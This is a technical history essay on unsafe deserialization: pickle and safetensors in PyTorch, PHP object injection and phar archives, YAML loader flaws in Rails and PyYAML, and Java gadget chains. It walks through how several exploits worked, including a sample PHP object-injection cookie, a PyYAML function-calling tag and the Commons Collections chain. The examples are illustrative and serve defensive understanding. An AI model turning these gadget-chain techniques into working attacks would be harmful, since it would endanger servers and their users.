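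Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* lists Transformers among the projects that use the format, along with CivitAI, a site for sharing image models, and a popular interface for Stable Diffusion. Support in Transformers mattered most for ordinary users because `from_pretrained` picks the files to download, so someone could move from pickle to safetensors without knowing that either format existed. Hugging Face now describes safetensors as the default format for distributing models on its site, and has deprecated saving models as pickle in its own tools, meaning that it plans to remove the feature.

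### Safetensors and `torch.save` in 2026

On 8 April 2026, at a conference in Paris, the PyTorch Foundation (2026) announced that safetensors had joined it. The Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, also hosts PyTorch. The safetensors trademark, code repository and governance moved there from Hugging Face, though Hugging Face's two main developers still lead the project.

This made safetensors a sister project of PyTorch but did not change what `torch.save` writes. Hugging Face said in its announcement that it was working with PyTorch's developers so that safetensors "may be used within PyTorch core". The version 2.11 reference page, *torch.save*, lists options for the pickle module and pickle version but none for safetensors. In version 2.13, `torch.save` still uses pickle by default, according to the documentation. PyTorch (2026) released version 2.15 on 28 October, and its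 list of main changes covered communication between graphics processors, faster language models and new hardware, but no new file format. In *Building the Open Intelligence Layer*, a review of the Foundation's work dated 4 December, Simpson (2026) lists safetensors as a separate project and expects PyTorch 2.16 before the end of the year.

PyTorch 2.8 added safetensors support to Distributed Checkpointing, a tool for saving very large models from many machines at once, so large laboratories have a built-in way to avoid pickle. The command taught in the basic tutorial, `torch.save(model.state_dict(), "run.pt")`, still writes a pickle file.

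### How much pickle remains

The best count of popular models is still Kellas and colleagues' from March 2025, which found at least one pickle model in 44.9% of the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Many of these repositories also had a safetensors version, because people who convert a model often leave the old file in place. Repositories with both formats had about 1.7 billion downloads a month, and those with only pickle had more than 400 million. The pickle-only group included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models and more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel. The restricted loader's refusal rate of 15.4% applies only to this group. Where a repository also has a safetensors copy, most users can load that instead.

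March 2025 was also only two months after the release of PyTorch 2.6, so the count can't show whether the new default led people to change formats. It may not, because a pickled state dict still loads without errors under that default, which gives its author no reason to convert it. The number of pickle files is now a poorer measure of danger than it was in 2022, since a file that is dangerous to load in an old version of PyTorch can be harmless in a current one.

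More recently, Ohayon and colleagues reported that users uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle files to Hugging Face over two quarters, against about 900,000 safetensors files. That would make pickle 59% of the total for the two formats, but not necessarily 59% of new models' weights. Transformers automatically saves the settings of a training run in a small pickle called `training_args.bin`, so a person who stores the weights in safetensors may upload a pickle as well. Ohayon and colleagues also put the number of pickle-based models on the site at more than 1.5 million, but this figure is doubtful because elsewhere in the paper they give the same number for all the site's repositories.

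Those small settings files also distort counts of unsafe models, because they use `getattr`, which scanners treat as suspicious. Ohayon and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the files that scanners mark as unsafe on Hugging Face are false alarms. If a report counts tens of thousands of flagged models, only a few hundred or fewer may be malicious.

Ohayon and colleagues tried to reduce these errors with a scanner that checks how often each pickle instruction occurs in a file, as well as the names of the functions. They tested it on 727 files from Hugging Face, 79 of them malicious. It scored 90% on a measure that combines the share of malicious files caught with the share of alarms that were correct, while four existing scanners scored between 7% and 63%. An attacker who knows the method could presumably add harmless instructions to make a malicious file look ordinary, though the scanner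 caught all nine files that other researchers had built to evade detection.

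## PHP: unserialize and phar archives

PHP is a programming language for websites, and its `unserialize` function rebuilds objects from stored data, much as Python's `pickle.loads` does. Web programmers had more reason than machine-learning researchers to distrust the data they loaded, since anyone can visit a public website. Even so, many PHP sites passed visitors' data to `unserialize` for years. In 2018 a security researcher showed that PHP could also rebuild objects when a program only checked whether a file existed.

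### Why sites unserialized visitors' data

A web server handles each request separately, so a site has to store any data it needs from one page to the next. It can keep the data on the server, in a record called a session, and give the browser only an identifying number. It can also send the data to the browser in a cookie or a hidden form field and read it back with the next request. The second method needs no storage on the server, but visitors can edit anything their browsers send.

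Cookies and form fields hold text, and PHP's `serialize` function turns a nested table into a single line of text. Stefan Esser, a German security researcher who had also worked on PHP itself, describes an example in *Utilizing Code Reuse/ROP in PHP Application Exploits* (2010). TikiWiki, a program for building collaborative websites, kept a visitor's list of pages to print in a hidden field and unserialized it when the form came back. Esser thought developers did this because it was easy and they didn't know that unserializing the data could run code. PHP had no built-in JSON functions until version 5.2, in 2006.

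Altered serialized data could do harm even if it contained no objects. *Shocking News in PHP Exploitation*, a talk by Esser (2009), described a site that kept a username and password in a serialized cookie and compared them with the administrator's using PHP's loose comparison, `==`. This operator treats the value `true` as equal to almost any text, so a visitor who replaced both entries with `true` became an administrator. The programmer had assumed that the cookie would contain text because the site had put text there.

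### Object injection and gadgets

Serialized text can also name a class. `unserialize` then creates an object of that class and fills in its properties, including private ones that code outside the class can't normally change. An attacker who controls the text can therefore choose which objects the program creates and what they contain. Security researchers call this object injection.

The attacker can't send any code this way, but PHP runs some of an object's methods automatically. It calls `__wakeup` after rebuilding an object and `__destruct` when the program has finished with it. Programmers use these methods for routine work such as reopening a database connection or deleting a temporary file. Existing code that an attacker can use like this is called a gadget.

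This example has a logger class that writes a line to a file when PHP discards the object:

```php
class Logger {
    public $file = "visits.log";
    public $line = "";

    function __destruct() {
        file_put_contents($this->file, $this->line);
    }
}

$settings = unserialize($_COOKIE["settings"]);   // the site expects a table
```

The first line below is a cookie the site might have made, a table that links "color" to "blue". The second is one that a visitor typed in its place:

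```
a:1:{s:5:"color";s:4:"blue";}
O:6:"Logger":2:{s:4:"file";s:9:"hello.txt";s:4:"line";s:5:"Hello";}
```

The second line describes a `Logger` object with two properties. PHP builds the object, and when PHP later discards the object, its `__destruct` method writes "Hello" to `hello.txt`. Even if the site checked that `$settings` was a table and rejected anything else, PHP would still discard the object and run the method. Similarly, checking that a loaded pickle is a state dict comes too late, because a malicious pickle runs its code during loading.

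`Logger` is harmless as long as the site's programmer chooses the file and the line written to it. But an attacker could choose a file in the site's public folder and a line of PHP, and the server would run that line when somebody opened the file.

### Esser's chains

Object injection was hard to exploit in PHP 4. Few classes had a `__wakeup` method, and Esser found those methods harmless. PHP 5 added `__destruct` and autoloading, which loads the code for a class when a program first needs it. With autoloading, an attacker could often use any class in the application, including those the attacked page never used.

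Esser had looked for a realistic example for years, but his best demonstration so far could only delete a file. But by 2009, many programmers were building sites on shared frameworks, so a set of gadgets in one framework could work against many sites. In the Zend Framework, he found ways to upload files and, in newer versions, to send email and run PHP code.

Esser stressed that the vulnerability was in applications that passed visitors' data to `unserialize`, not in the Zend Framework. One was PHPIDS, a tool for detecting attacks on websites. Esser (2009) reported in *PHPIDS Unserialize() Vulnerability* that PHPIDS unserialized a cookie, so adding it to a Zend site could give attackers a way in.

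At the Black Hat conference in July 2010, Esser called the technique property-oriented programming, because the attacker works by setting objects' properties. One of his examples also started with a logger:

1. When PHP discards a `Zend_Log` object, its destructor shuts down each of the log writers stored in it.
2. The attacker has stored a writer that sends the log by email. Before it shuts down, it asks a layout object to prepare the message.
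3. The layout object passes its own name through a filter object.
4. The filter replaces text that matches a pattern. PHP's patterns had an option at the time that ran the replacement text as code, and the attacker has turned it on.

Each class runs its ordinary code, and the attacker chooses only which object comes next. This sequence is a gadget chain, and attackers used the same idea against Java in 2015.

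Finding a chain took skill, but other attackers could reuse it on any site with the same framework. Calif's *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP* describes PHPGGC, a 2017 tool with ready-made chains for every major PHP framework.

### The attacks on Joomla in 2015

Joomla, a popular program for managing websites, had a less obvious version of the problem (CVE-2015-8562). It saved each visitor's session in a database, including the User-Agent, a line of text that identifies the browser. Visitors can set this text to anything. Joomla! (2015) reported that versions 1.5.0 to 3.4.5 did not filter it properly, which let attackers run code on the server.

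PHP unserializes a session automatically on the visitor's next request. The session format records the length of each piece of text, and PHP should treat that many characters as plain text, which should make it safe to store a stranger's text in a session. Sucuri, a website-security company, explained that attackers got around this by including a character the database could not store. The database cut the text off at that point, so the recorded length no longer matched the text.

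The attack depended on a bug in some versions of PHP. PHP should have rejected a session with a wrong length, which is why several readers commented that the attack could not work, but the bug let part of the attacker's text through as new objects. Joomla! (2015) called this bug the root cause in a second notice a week later. PHP's developers had fixed it in September, three months before the attacks, so only sites whose servers still had an older version were at risk.

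Sucuri's *Critical 0-day Remote Command Execution Vulnerability in Joomla* (2015) dates the first attack the company saw to 12 December, two days before Joomla released its fix. By 14 December, attackers were trying nearly every site Sucuri monitored. Cloudflare's *A Different Kind of POP* (2015), published on 17 December, reports 16,413 blocked attacks since someone published a working exploit. These were attempts, and the number of sites that attackers took over is unknown.

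Cloudflare also wrote that most languages had this class of bug, and listed Python's pickle as an example. PyTorch came out 13 months later.

### Thomas and phar archives

A phar archive packs a PHP application into one file. It can also hold metadata, which may be any value PHP can serialize, including an object. PHP's ordinary file functions accept addresses that begin with `phar://`, so a program can read a file inside the archive without unpacking it.

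In August 2018, Sam Thomas of the security company Secarma showed at Black Hat that PHP file functions also unserialized the metadata in phar archives. *It's a PHP unserialization vulnerability Jim, but not as we know it* (Thomas, 2018) describes a test archive containing an object whose destructor prints a word. When Thomas passed the archive's address to `file_exists`, which only checks whether a file exists, the word appeared, even if the archive did not contain the file he asked about.

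To exploit this, an attacker had to get an archive onto the server and then make the site check a file path whose beginning the attacker controlled. The first step was often easy because many sites accept pictures, and Thomas could make a phar archive that was also a valid JPEG. The second step relied on flaws that security testers had considered minor, because letting a stranger choose the path for `file_exists` seemed to reveal very little. The attacker also needed a suitable gadget chain in the site's code.

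Thomas demonstrated the attack on three widely used programs, all of which called `file_exists`. Typo3, a program for managing websites, called it while processing links, and WordPress called it while handling thumbnails. TCPDF, a library that turns web pages into PDF files, called it to check whether an image was stored locally. Typo3's developers fixed their flaw within five weeks, but the WordPress developers still had not fixed theirs almost 18 months after Thomas reported it. The Zero Day Initiative's *A Series of Unfortunate Images* describes how other researchers soon used the method against Drupal.

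In each case, code that seemed only to inspect a file was rebuilding objects from it. A programmer could have read the warning about `unserialize`, searched the site's code for calls to it, found none, and still been vulnerable. People who loaded `.pth` files were in a similar position, although `torch.load` returns objects from the file, so a user might wonder how it builds them, while `file_exists` returns only true or false.

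### The allowed_classes option

Stanislav Malyshev, a PHP developer, proposed in 2013 that programmers should be able to limit which classes `unserialize` may use. In its final form, the option works like this:

```php
unserialize($text);                                    // any class, as before
unserialize($text, ["allowed_classes" => false]);      // no objects
unserialize($text, ["allowed_classes" => ["Basket"]]); // only this class
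```

If the text names a class that isn't allowed, PHP builds a placeholder object without the class's methods, so no destructor runs. PHP's *Filtered unserialize()*, the design document for the option, argues that experts warned against unserializing untrusted data mainly because PHP had no such filter. It adds that many applications would keep using the function despite the advice.

PHP's developers approved the option by 17 votes to 6 in November 2014, and it arrived in PHP 7.0. In the discussion of the vote (Malyshev, 2014), one opponent said the option would encourage people to use `unserialize` on visitors' data. The worry was reasonable, but many programmers were already doing this without any filter.

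More seriously, the ordinary call still accepted every class, to avoid breaking existing applications. PyTorch's developers made the same choice when they introduced `weights_only`. The option also did not cover sessions. The reason given in the document was that untrusted data was "very unlikely" to get into them as serialized data. The attacks on Joomla began a little over a year after the vote.

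Those attacks led to another proposal, *Secure serialization by authentication code* (Ohgaki, 2015), which would have PHP sign serialized data and check the signature before unserializing it. Programmers could already do this themselves but rarely did. The proposal is still marked as under discussion.

### The security policy of 2017

`unserialize` also had many bugs, mostly memory errors that could let an attacker run code without gadgets. In August 2017 Nikita Popov, a PHP developer, asked on the developers' mailing list why one of these bugs no longer counted as a security bug. Another developer replied that classing them as security bugs had been a mistake, because it implied that `unserialize` was supposed to be secure. The developers would keep fixing them as ordinary bugs. Van Rossum and Peters had made nearly the same argument when they removed pickle's safety checks in 2003.

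Malyshev thought `unserialize` could not be made safe without a complete rewrite, and perhaps not even then. The main difficulty was references, which let one part of the data point to another. Popov agreed with the new policy but suggested that people who allowed no classes should be able to expect safety. Christoph Becker, another participant, answered with the example of an array that contains itself. It has no objects, but an ordinary function that works through every entry would never finish.

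The security researcher Sean Heelan opposed the change. In *Fuzzing PHP's unserialize Function*, Heelan (2017) recommended regular fuzzing, which means feeding a program many altered inputs to see which ones crash it. In Popov's summary, Heelan also argued that gadgets are hard to use against a private application because the attacker has to know its classes, whereas an attacker can exploit a bug in `unserialize` without that knowledge.

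Calif recounts how researchers broke into Pornhub in 2016 through two memory bugs in PHP, though the researchers concluded that nobody should unserialize visitors' data. The Joomla attacks had also depended on a bug in PHP, and Joomla's programmers had not themselves passed the User-Agent to `unserialize`. PHP's developers were right that fixing bugs would not make the function safe for strangers' data. But sites that already used it on such data still needed the fixes urgently, and administrators may be slower to install an update that isn't labeled as a security fix.

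### The end of automatic phar loading

The phar problem was easier to solve. Less than two weeks after Thomas's talk, korvinszanto (2018) filed *Disable the ability to use concrete types in PHAR metadata*, asking PHP's developers to stop archives from creating objects this way. The developer who took on the request noted that someone calling a file function could not prevent it.

PHP 8.0 fixed the problem by unserializing phar metadata only when a program calls `getMetadata()`. PHP's *Don't automatically unserialize Phar metadata outside getMetadata()* (2020) records a vote of 25 to 0. The change was likely to break very little, since many archives have no metadata and most of the rest store only simple values. Refusing objects by default in `unserialize` would have broken far more programs.

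The new behavior protected programmers who had never heard of the problem. Typo3 had been running its own guard against phar attacks on every request, and Hader (2022), in *Drop typo3/phar-stream-wrapper due to improved handling in PHP*, proposed removing it because PHP's changes had made it unnecessary. Calling `getMetadata()` on an untrusted archive can still run code, as PHP's *Phar::getMetadata* warns.

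For `unserialize` itself, PHP still relies mainly on a warning. The manual page, PHP's *unserialize*, warns against passing untrusted data to the function, even with `allowed_classes` set, because doing so can run code. It recommends JSON for data sent to the user and a `hash_hmac` signature for serialized data stored outside the program.

Some programmers still unserialize visitors' data. In May 2026 the vulnerability database GCVE listed a flaw in a WordPress plugin for user profiles and registration. The flaw let anyone with a basic account inject objects through a form. The plugin called `maybe_unserialize()`, a WordPress function that unserializes text that appears to be serialized.

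## YAML: Ruby on Rails in 2013 and PyYAML's default

YAML is a text format, easy to read and write by hand, that programmers use mostly for settings. The usual YAML loaders in Ruby and Python could build almost any object a file named, so a file that looked like a list of settings could run code. In January 2013 this exposed nearly every site built with Ruby on Rails, a popular web framework, to attack. PyYAML, Python's main YAML library, had the same weakness in its `yaml.load` function.

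### Tags in a settings file

The settings for training a small model might look like this in YAML:

```yaml
learning_rate: 0.001
layers: 2
started: 2018-06-26
version: !!str 2018
```

The loader automatically reads 0.001 as a number and 2018-06-26 as a date. The last line has a tag, which begins with an exclamation mark and specifies the type. Here `!!str` makes the loader read 2018 as text instead of a number.

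A tag can also name a type that only one program uses, and this let Ruby's and Python's loaders store objects of any class. In Ruby, the tag `!ruby/object:Point` made the loader create an object of the class `Point` and fill in its properties from the lines below. PyYAML also had a tag for calling functions:

```yaml
learning_rate: 0.001
layers: !!python/object/apply:max [2, 3]
```

When an old version of `yaml.load` read this file, Python called its `max` function, which picks the larger of two numbers, and set `layers` to 3. The file's author could just as easily have named a function that runs system commands.

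YAML Language Development Team's *YAML Ain't Markup Language (YAML™) version 1.2* (2021) lists human readability first among the format's goals. It says that people often use YAML for configuration, but that it has always been a complete serialization language. Programmers who had only seen YAML in settings files had little reason to expect this. Someone who opened the file above might notice the odd tag, which nobody could expect to do with a pickle, but a web server loads a stranger's YAML without anyone looking at it.

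### From a web request to a Ruby object

The Rails flaw, CVE-2013-0156, came from the way Rails turned the contents of a web request into values for the application:

1. A visitor sent a request with XML in it. XML is an older text format for data, and Rails accepted it by default. Insinuator's *Analysis of Rails XML Parameter Parsing Vulnerability* (2013) says that many Rails developers seemed not to know this.
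2. The XML could ask Rails to convert a value. For example, `type="integer"` turned the text "1" into a number, which saved programmers from writing the conversion themselves.
3. The list of conversions also included `yaml`. Rails passed any text with that label to Ruby's `YAML.load`.
4. The YAML named a Ruby class. The loader built the object, and Rails handed it to the application in place of the text or number the programmer expected.

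A site was therefore at risk even if its programmers had never used XML or YAML in a request. Rails's developers already knew that YAML from untrusted sources was dangerous. Rails could read requests written directly in YAML, but they had turned this feature on by default only in version 1.1.0, according to Patterson (2013), in *Multiple vulnerabilities in parameter parsing in Action Pack (CVE-2013-0156)*. They had overlooked that the XML converter could also pass data to the YAML loader.

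As in PHP, an attacker still needed a gadget to do harm. Felix Wilhelm, who wrote Insinuator's analysis, did not publish the ways he had found to run code, but he demonstrated an attack on a database. He built an object that Rails treated as a finished piece of a database query and inserted without the usual cleaning. This let him read any entry in the database of Redmine, a project-management program, without logging in.

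Running code required a different tag, meant for classes that behave like tables. Gemfury's *Vulnerability Explained* (2013) describes how the loader created an object of the class and then added each entry with the class's own method for adding entries, without checking that the class was really a kind of table. One class included in every Rails application, part of the code that matches web addresses to pages, put the name of each new entry into a piece of Ruby code and ran it.

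Aaron Patterson, a Rails developer, published the advisory on 8 January 2013. He listed all versions of Rails as affected and told users to upgrade or apply a workaround immediately. CERT/CC gave the flaw a severity score of 10, the maximum.

### Attack tools within days

The security company Rapid7 makes Metasploit, a collection of ready-made attacks for testing systems. Metasploit's web interface used Rails, so Rapid7 had to patch its own product before studying the flaw. Rapid7's *Serialization Mischief in Ruby Land (CVE-2013-0156)* (2013) reports that a quick search on the day of the advisory found no obvious way to run code. By the following afternoon, Rapid7 had a method that worked only from the same machine. An anonymous contributor then pointed out the class that runs the names of its entries as code, and Rapid7 released an attack module for Rails 2 and 3, probably within two days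 of the advisory.

From then on attackers needed little skill. Kalzumeus' *What the Rails Security Issue Means for Your Startup* (2013), by a developer who had to patch his own sites, explains that they could send the same four requests to every server on the internet without first finding out which ones used Rails. Unfinished applications on a programmer's laptop were also at risk, because a web page could make the programmer's browser send the request.

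A second flaw, CVE-2013-0333, became public on 28 January. Almost all JSON is valid YAML, and some versions of Rails used the YAML loader to read JSON. JSON's limits don't protect a program that passes the text to a loader that accepts more than JSON.

### The break-in at RubyGems.org

RubyGems.org is the main website for Ruby packages, called gems. Each gem contains a description in YAML with its name, version and list of files. The site read each uploaded gem's description with `YAML.load`, and on 30 January 2013 somebody uploaded a gem that ran code on the server. Softpedia's *RubyGems Put in Maintenance Mode After User Uploaded Malicious Gem* says a user had reported the flaw to RubyGems about a week earlier.

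Kalzumeus points out that the intruder did not use the Rails flaws that developers had just patched. The patches stopped Rails from passing visitors' requests to the YAML loader, but RubyGems.org was itself calling the loader on strangers' files.

A gem normally contains code that its users intend to run, so a malicious description would have added little to the risk of installing one. But the website only needed to store and list gems, not to run code from them. The intruder could also have used the server to alter other people's gems and so reach everyone who installed them.

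Evan's *Data Verification* (2013) describes how volunteers checked the gems for tampering. They downloaded every gem, calculated its hash, and compared it with the hashes of copies on other people's servers, which confirmed 95% of the gems. After they accounted for withdrawn and recent gems, 80 prerelease gems remained unconfirmed, and they removed these from the site. They found no sign of tampering. Gemfury puts the whole recovery at 53 hours, and Linux Magazine's *Handling critical security vulnerabilities* (2013) says the intruder was not malicious.

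Meyer (2013) reports in *Post-Mortem* that Travis CI, a service that automatically tests programmers' code, looked into the break-in and found that it was vulnerable too. Its users supplied their settings in a YAML file, so the service was loading configuration written by strangers.

RubyGems.org had the same bug again four years later. RubyGems' *Unsafe object deserialization vulnerability* (2017) explains that gems also stored their checksums in YAML, and that the site read these with an ordinary `YAML.load`. This time RubyGems could not rule out that someone had altered a gem. Its developers already knew the danger from 2013, but they had missed a call, which is easy to do when the standard loading function is unsafe.

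### Ruby's safe default in 2021

In May 2013, four months after the advisory, Patterson added a function called `safe_load` to Psych, Ruby's YAML library. It accepted only basic types unless the programmer permitted others. The ordinary `load` still built any object. Patterson made the safe behavior the default on 17 May 2021, according to Ruby's record of changes, and moved the old behavior to a new function, `unsafe_load`. The change appeared in Psych 4.0.0 and reached most Ruby users with Ruby 3.1 that December.

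Psych 4's change to `load` broke a good deal of code. Shibata, in *Incompatible changes with Psych 4.0.0*, reported that `load` now refused the objects that describe gems, as well as symbols, a basic Ruby type common in settings files. Ctrl.blog's *Ruby 3.1’s incompatible changes to its YAML module (Psych 4)* lists parts of Ruby's standard library, Rails and the program that generated the blog among the code that broke, and complains that developers had no advance warning. PyTorch's developers handled this better when they warned users for several months before changing `torch.load`.

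One participant in Ruby's discussion of Shibata's report suggested a looser default for `load_file`, which reads YAML from disk, because most such files held settings and not data from visitors. That is probably true, but the same assumption had made YAML seem harmless, and somebody may have uploaded or downloaded the file on disk.

Rails's developers also had to adapt to Patterson's change. Two days later, in *Fix ruby-master test suite (Psych 4.0.0)*, Boussier (2021) switched a number of calls to `unsafe_load` on the grounds that the YAML came from trustworthy sources. That was a reasonable choice for Rails's own files, and anyone who copies the code can see from the function's name that it needs thought.

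### The short name in PyYAML

PyYAML is the closest parallel to PyTorch, because for years the function with the obvious name, `yaml.load`, was the dangerous one. Kirill Simonov released the library in May 2006 and deliberately gave it the same abilities as pickle. It always had a safer function, `safe_load`, and a warning in the manual, which called `yaml.load` "as powerful as pickle.load" and pointed readers to `safe_load`. That warning was better than anything PyTorch's users had before 2022, because it explained the danger and offered a replacement.

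Many programmers did not realize that `yaml.load` was unsafe. In Serendipidata's *Designing Safe APIs* (2019), a developer admits assuming that it worked like `json.load`, which only reads data. The developer learned otherwise in June 2018 from an article about common security mistakes, then replaced the calls in projects at work. By then people were downloading PyYAML more than a million times a day. Rauhamaa (2017), in *PyYaml not using Yaml 1.2?*, had made a similar complaint about the function's name on a Python mailing list.

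In August 2017 Alex Gaynor, a Python developer, proposed giving `load` the behavior of `safe_load` and renaming the old function `danger_load` (Gaynor 2017, *Make pyyaml safe by default*). One of PyYAML's two maintainers accepted the change about two hours later, but the next version, 4.1, did not come out until 26 June 2018. That evening Gaynor asked for an entry in the public list of vulnerabilities, because the old function made it so easy for programmers to make their own programs vulnerable (Gaynor 2018, *CVE for PyYAML RCE-factory API*). The flaw was listed as CVE-2017-18342.

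### Why the maintainers withdrew version 4.1

The maintainers removed version 4.1 two days later. In *PyYAML 4.2 Release Plan*, the maintainer Ingy döt Net (ingydotnet, 2018) attributes the removal to problems with a rushed release rather than to the safe default breaking too many programs. They had hurried because PyYAML did not work with the new Python 3.7. Their system for building the Windows packages then failed, and users were reporting other problems.

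Döt Net was "completely surprised" to find Gaynor's change in the release. He thought it was a good idea but not ready, and removed it. He wrote that `load` might be a can of gasoline, but nothing was on fire. He objected that the change would affect a great deal of existing code, that "danger" was a misleading name for a function many people used safely, and that `safe_load` had been available all along.

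Elhage explained the slow uptake of `weights_only` in much the same way. döt Net's argument was a fair reason to take a few months over the change, and McVittie, who worked on the Linux distribution Debian, also thought the safe default needed a planned transition (McVittie, 2019, in *pyyaml*). But the argument was a poor reason to keep the old default indefinitely. Rails had no apparent emergency either until January 2013, and Rapid7 then needed only a day or two to build an attack tool.

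Meanwhile GitHub was sending security alerts to projects that used PyYAML, although there was no fixed version to install. In the PyYAML thread *Security fixe reported by github*, one user asked how developers were supposed to know about the problem, and another answered that they should read the manual. A third compared unsafe defaults to guns without safety locks. The most practical objection came from someone who used PyYAML only through other people's libraries and had no way of knowing how they called it. A safe default would have helped that person, but advice to call `safe_load` did not.

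### The new loader and its flaws

PyYAML 5.1, released in March 2019, was a compromise. Calling `yaml.load` without naming a loader still worked, but it printed a warning and used a new loader, `FullLoader`, which was supposed to accept all the old tags without importing modules or calling functions. The maintainers ruled out `safe_load` as the default because it handles only part of YAML. According to PyYAML's page on the change, switching to it was "not feasible" with so many users.

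The warning led at least some developers to change their code. Dask, a Python library for processing large datasets, switched to `safe_load` three days after the release, when a user reported the warning. As with Gorski's warning about weak encryption, developers saw it while running their code, and a replacement was available.

`FullLoader` was less successful because it blocked ordinary functions but still created objects of many classes, and in Python creating an object can run code. PyYAML's *FullLoader is not much safer than UnsafeLoader* describes attacks that used only classes from Python's standard library. The maintainers removed one tag from the loader in version 5.2 and added another restriction in 5.3.1. In July 2020 somebody found new attacks, and the maintainers told users to avoid `FullLoader` for the time being. Version 5.4 removed the tags for arbitrary Python objects.

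| PyYAML version | Date | What `yaml.load(text)` did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.01 | May 2006 | Built any object and called any function |
| 4.1, withdrawn | June 2018 | The same as `safe_load` |
| 5.1 | March 2019 | Printed a warning and used `FullLoader` |
| 5.4 | January 2021 | The same, without tags for arbitrary Python objects |
| 6.0 | October 2021 | Stopped with an error, because the caller must name a loader |

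These repairs support van Rossum's view that checks on a very powerful loader are hard to trust. They also support the case for the narrow loader that Python's developers discussed in 2001 but never added to pickle. `FullLoader` allowed everything except what its developers knew to be dangerous, so each new attack required another release. `safe_load` did not need these repairs because it allows only a short list of types.

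### A choice the caller has to make

Since version 6.0, which PyYAML's *CHANGES* dates to 13 October 2021, `yaml.load` has required a second argument naming the loader. The change broke every remaining call without one, including the many that only read simple settings. A safe default would have left those calls working and refused only files with special tags, so compatibility was a weak argument against it by then. Ruby's developers had made their YAML loader safe by default five months earlier.

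One advantage of requiring a choice is that a programmer who writes `Loader=yaml.SafeLoader` is protected under old versions of PyYAML too, while a bare `yaml.load(text)` would be safe or dangerous depending on the installed version. The same is true of writing `weights_only=True` in a call to `torch.load`.

But a programmer can easily choose the unsafe loader by mistake, because PyYAML kept, for compatibility, the harmless-sounding `yaml.Loader` as another name for it. Someone who sees an error about a missing `Loader` argument might well type `Loader=yaml.Loader`, which restores the behavior of 2006.

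### Did the lesson reach model files?

Many machine-learning projects keep their settings in YAML, so the people who wrote training scripts were among those who saw PyYAML's warning. Pylearn2's experiment files were YAML, and the `!pkl` tag that loaded a pickle was a YAML tag. A script from 2020 might have contained these two lines:

```python
settings = yaml.safe_load(open("settings.yaml"))   # basic types only
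weights = torch.load("downloaded_model.pth")       # any function
```

The first line protected the programmer from the settings file, even though that file was short enough to read and the programmer had often written it. The second line loaded a much larger file, perhaps from a stranger, with no protection.

Some programmers did see the connection between YAML and pickle. Wilhelm's analysis of the Rails flaw mentioned pickle and linked to Elhage's 2011 post. Tournoij discussed pickle, the Rails flaw and `yaml.load` together in an essay on Python's warnings, and thought the warning about pickle should be stronger. OpenStack's *Avoid dangerous file parsing and object serialization libraries*, a guideline for developers of cloud software, recommended `safe_load` for YAML but stated that there was "no safe alternative" for pickle. None of these texts mentioned model files.

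The clearest evidence from machine learning itself concerns YAML rather than pickle. Keras could save a model's architecture as YAML, and TensorFlow's version of Keras read it back with PyYAML's unsafe loader. In 2021 TensorFlow's developers treated this as a vulnerability, removed the feature and recommended JSON. A commenter on ingydotnet's release plan blamed PyYAML for changing its default too slowly. Another replied that TensorFlow's code had called `unsafe_load` by name. That call suggests someone had updated the code for PyYAML's new rules by choosing the option that kept everything working. Switching to JSON didn't solve the whole problem, because Keras still had Lambda layers.

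There is no sign that PyYAML's warning led anyone to change `torch.load`. One likely reason is that programmers could make the warning disappear by naming a loader or switching to `safe_load`, without learning that the danger came from rebuilding objects and applied to other formats. Even those who understood this could not make a similar change for checkpoints, because PyTorch did not yet have a restricted loader.

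## Java: the gadget chains of 2015

Java programs in large companies often sent each other serialized objects, and many would rebuild any object they received. In January 2015 two security researchers released a tool that could exploit this behavior to take control of a server, but hardly anyone reacted. That November another researcher used the tool against five widely used products, and Oracle issued a security alert for one of them four days later.

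### Sending objects between servers

Serialization has been part of Java since 1997. Once a programmer marks a class as `Serializable`, Java can turn its objects into bytes and rebuild them without further code. This suited business software, which often ran on several machines. A shop might have its website on one server and its order system on another. With RMI, Java's system for calling functions on other machines, the website could call the order system as if both were one program. Java serialized the order, sent the bytes and rebuilt the order at the other end, so nobody had to design a message format.

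*Towards Better Serialization*, a 2019 design note from OpenJDK, the project that develops Java, concludes that the language would probably not have become dominant without serialization. Other software came to depend on it too. In *What Do WebLogic, WebSphere, JBoss, Jenkins, OpenNMS, and Your Application Have in Common?* (2015), Stephen Breen of FoxGlove Security found serialized objects in cookies, web forms, server-management tools and companies' own network protocols.

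A program that received an order might contain this line:

```java
Order order = (Order) in.readObject();
```

`readObject` rebuilds whatever object the bytes describe. The cast `(Order)` then makes Java check that the result is an `Order` and stop with an error if it isn't. Eckenfels and Gregory, two members of the Apache Commons team, explained that Java has already run a good deal of code by the time it checks the type. Because Java is strict about types, a programmer could easily mistake this check for a safeguard.

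That code comes from the classes named in the bytes. A Java class can have its own `readObject` method, which Java runs while rebuilding an object of that class. Breen demonstrated this with a harmless class whose method adds an exclamation mark to a name. He saved the name "bob" and got back "bob!", although the saved file contained no exclamation mark.

An attacker sending the bytes could choose any serializable class on the server's classpath, which is all the code the program can load. A business server often had hundreds of libraries there, and an attacker could use one even if the program never did. As in PHP, the attacker could not send new code, only choose existing classes and fill in their contents.

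### How the Commons Collections chain worked

Apache Commons Collections is a free library of extra lists, tables and other containers for Java. One of its classes is a table that fills itself in. If a program asks for an entry that doesn't exist, the table gets a value from a helper object called a transformer. One kind of transformer calls a method by name. This example uses the two together to look up the lengths of words:

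```java
Map lengths = LazyMap.decorate(new HashMap(), InvokerTransformer.getInstance("length"));
lengths.get("apple");     // no entry yet, so the table calls length() and stores 5
```

Another transformer runs several others in order and passes each result to the next. These are sensible tools for handling data, but Java could serialize all of them. The name of the method to call was therefore stored as text in the bytes, and whoever wrote the bytes could choose it.

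An attacker also had to make the server look up a missing entry while it was rebuilding the table. A class in Java's own library made this possible because its `readObject` method examined a table stored inside the object. The attacker put a self-filling table there, behind a stand-in object that looked up an entry in the table when `readObject` tried to examine it. The entry was missing, so the table called its transformers, which called a series of methods that ended by running a system command. The command ran before the server checked whether it had received an `Order`.

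*An In-depth Study of Java Deserialization Remote-Code Execution Exploits and Vulnerabilities* (Sayar, Bartel and colleagues, 2022) counts seven methods in this chain, some from Commons Collections and the rest from Java itself. None was malicious or badly written for its normal purpose.

### Findings before 2015

Researchers had found similar flaws in Java software before. In September 2011, VMware announced a flaw in Spring, a popular framework for business applications, in *CVE-2011-2894*. Wouter Coekaerts had discovered that a client could make a Spring server run commands by sending it a serialized object.

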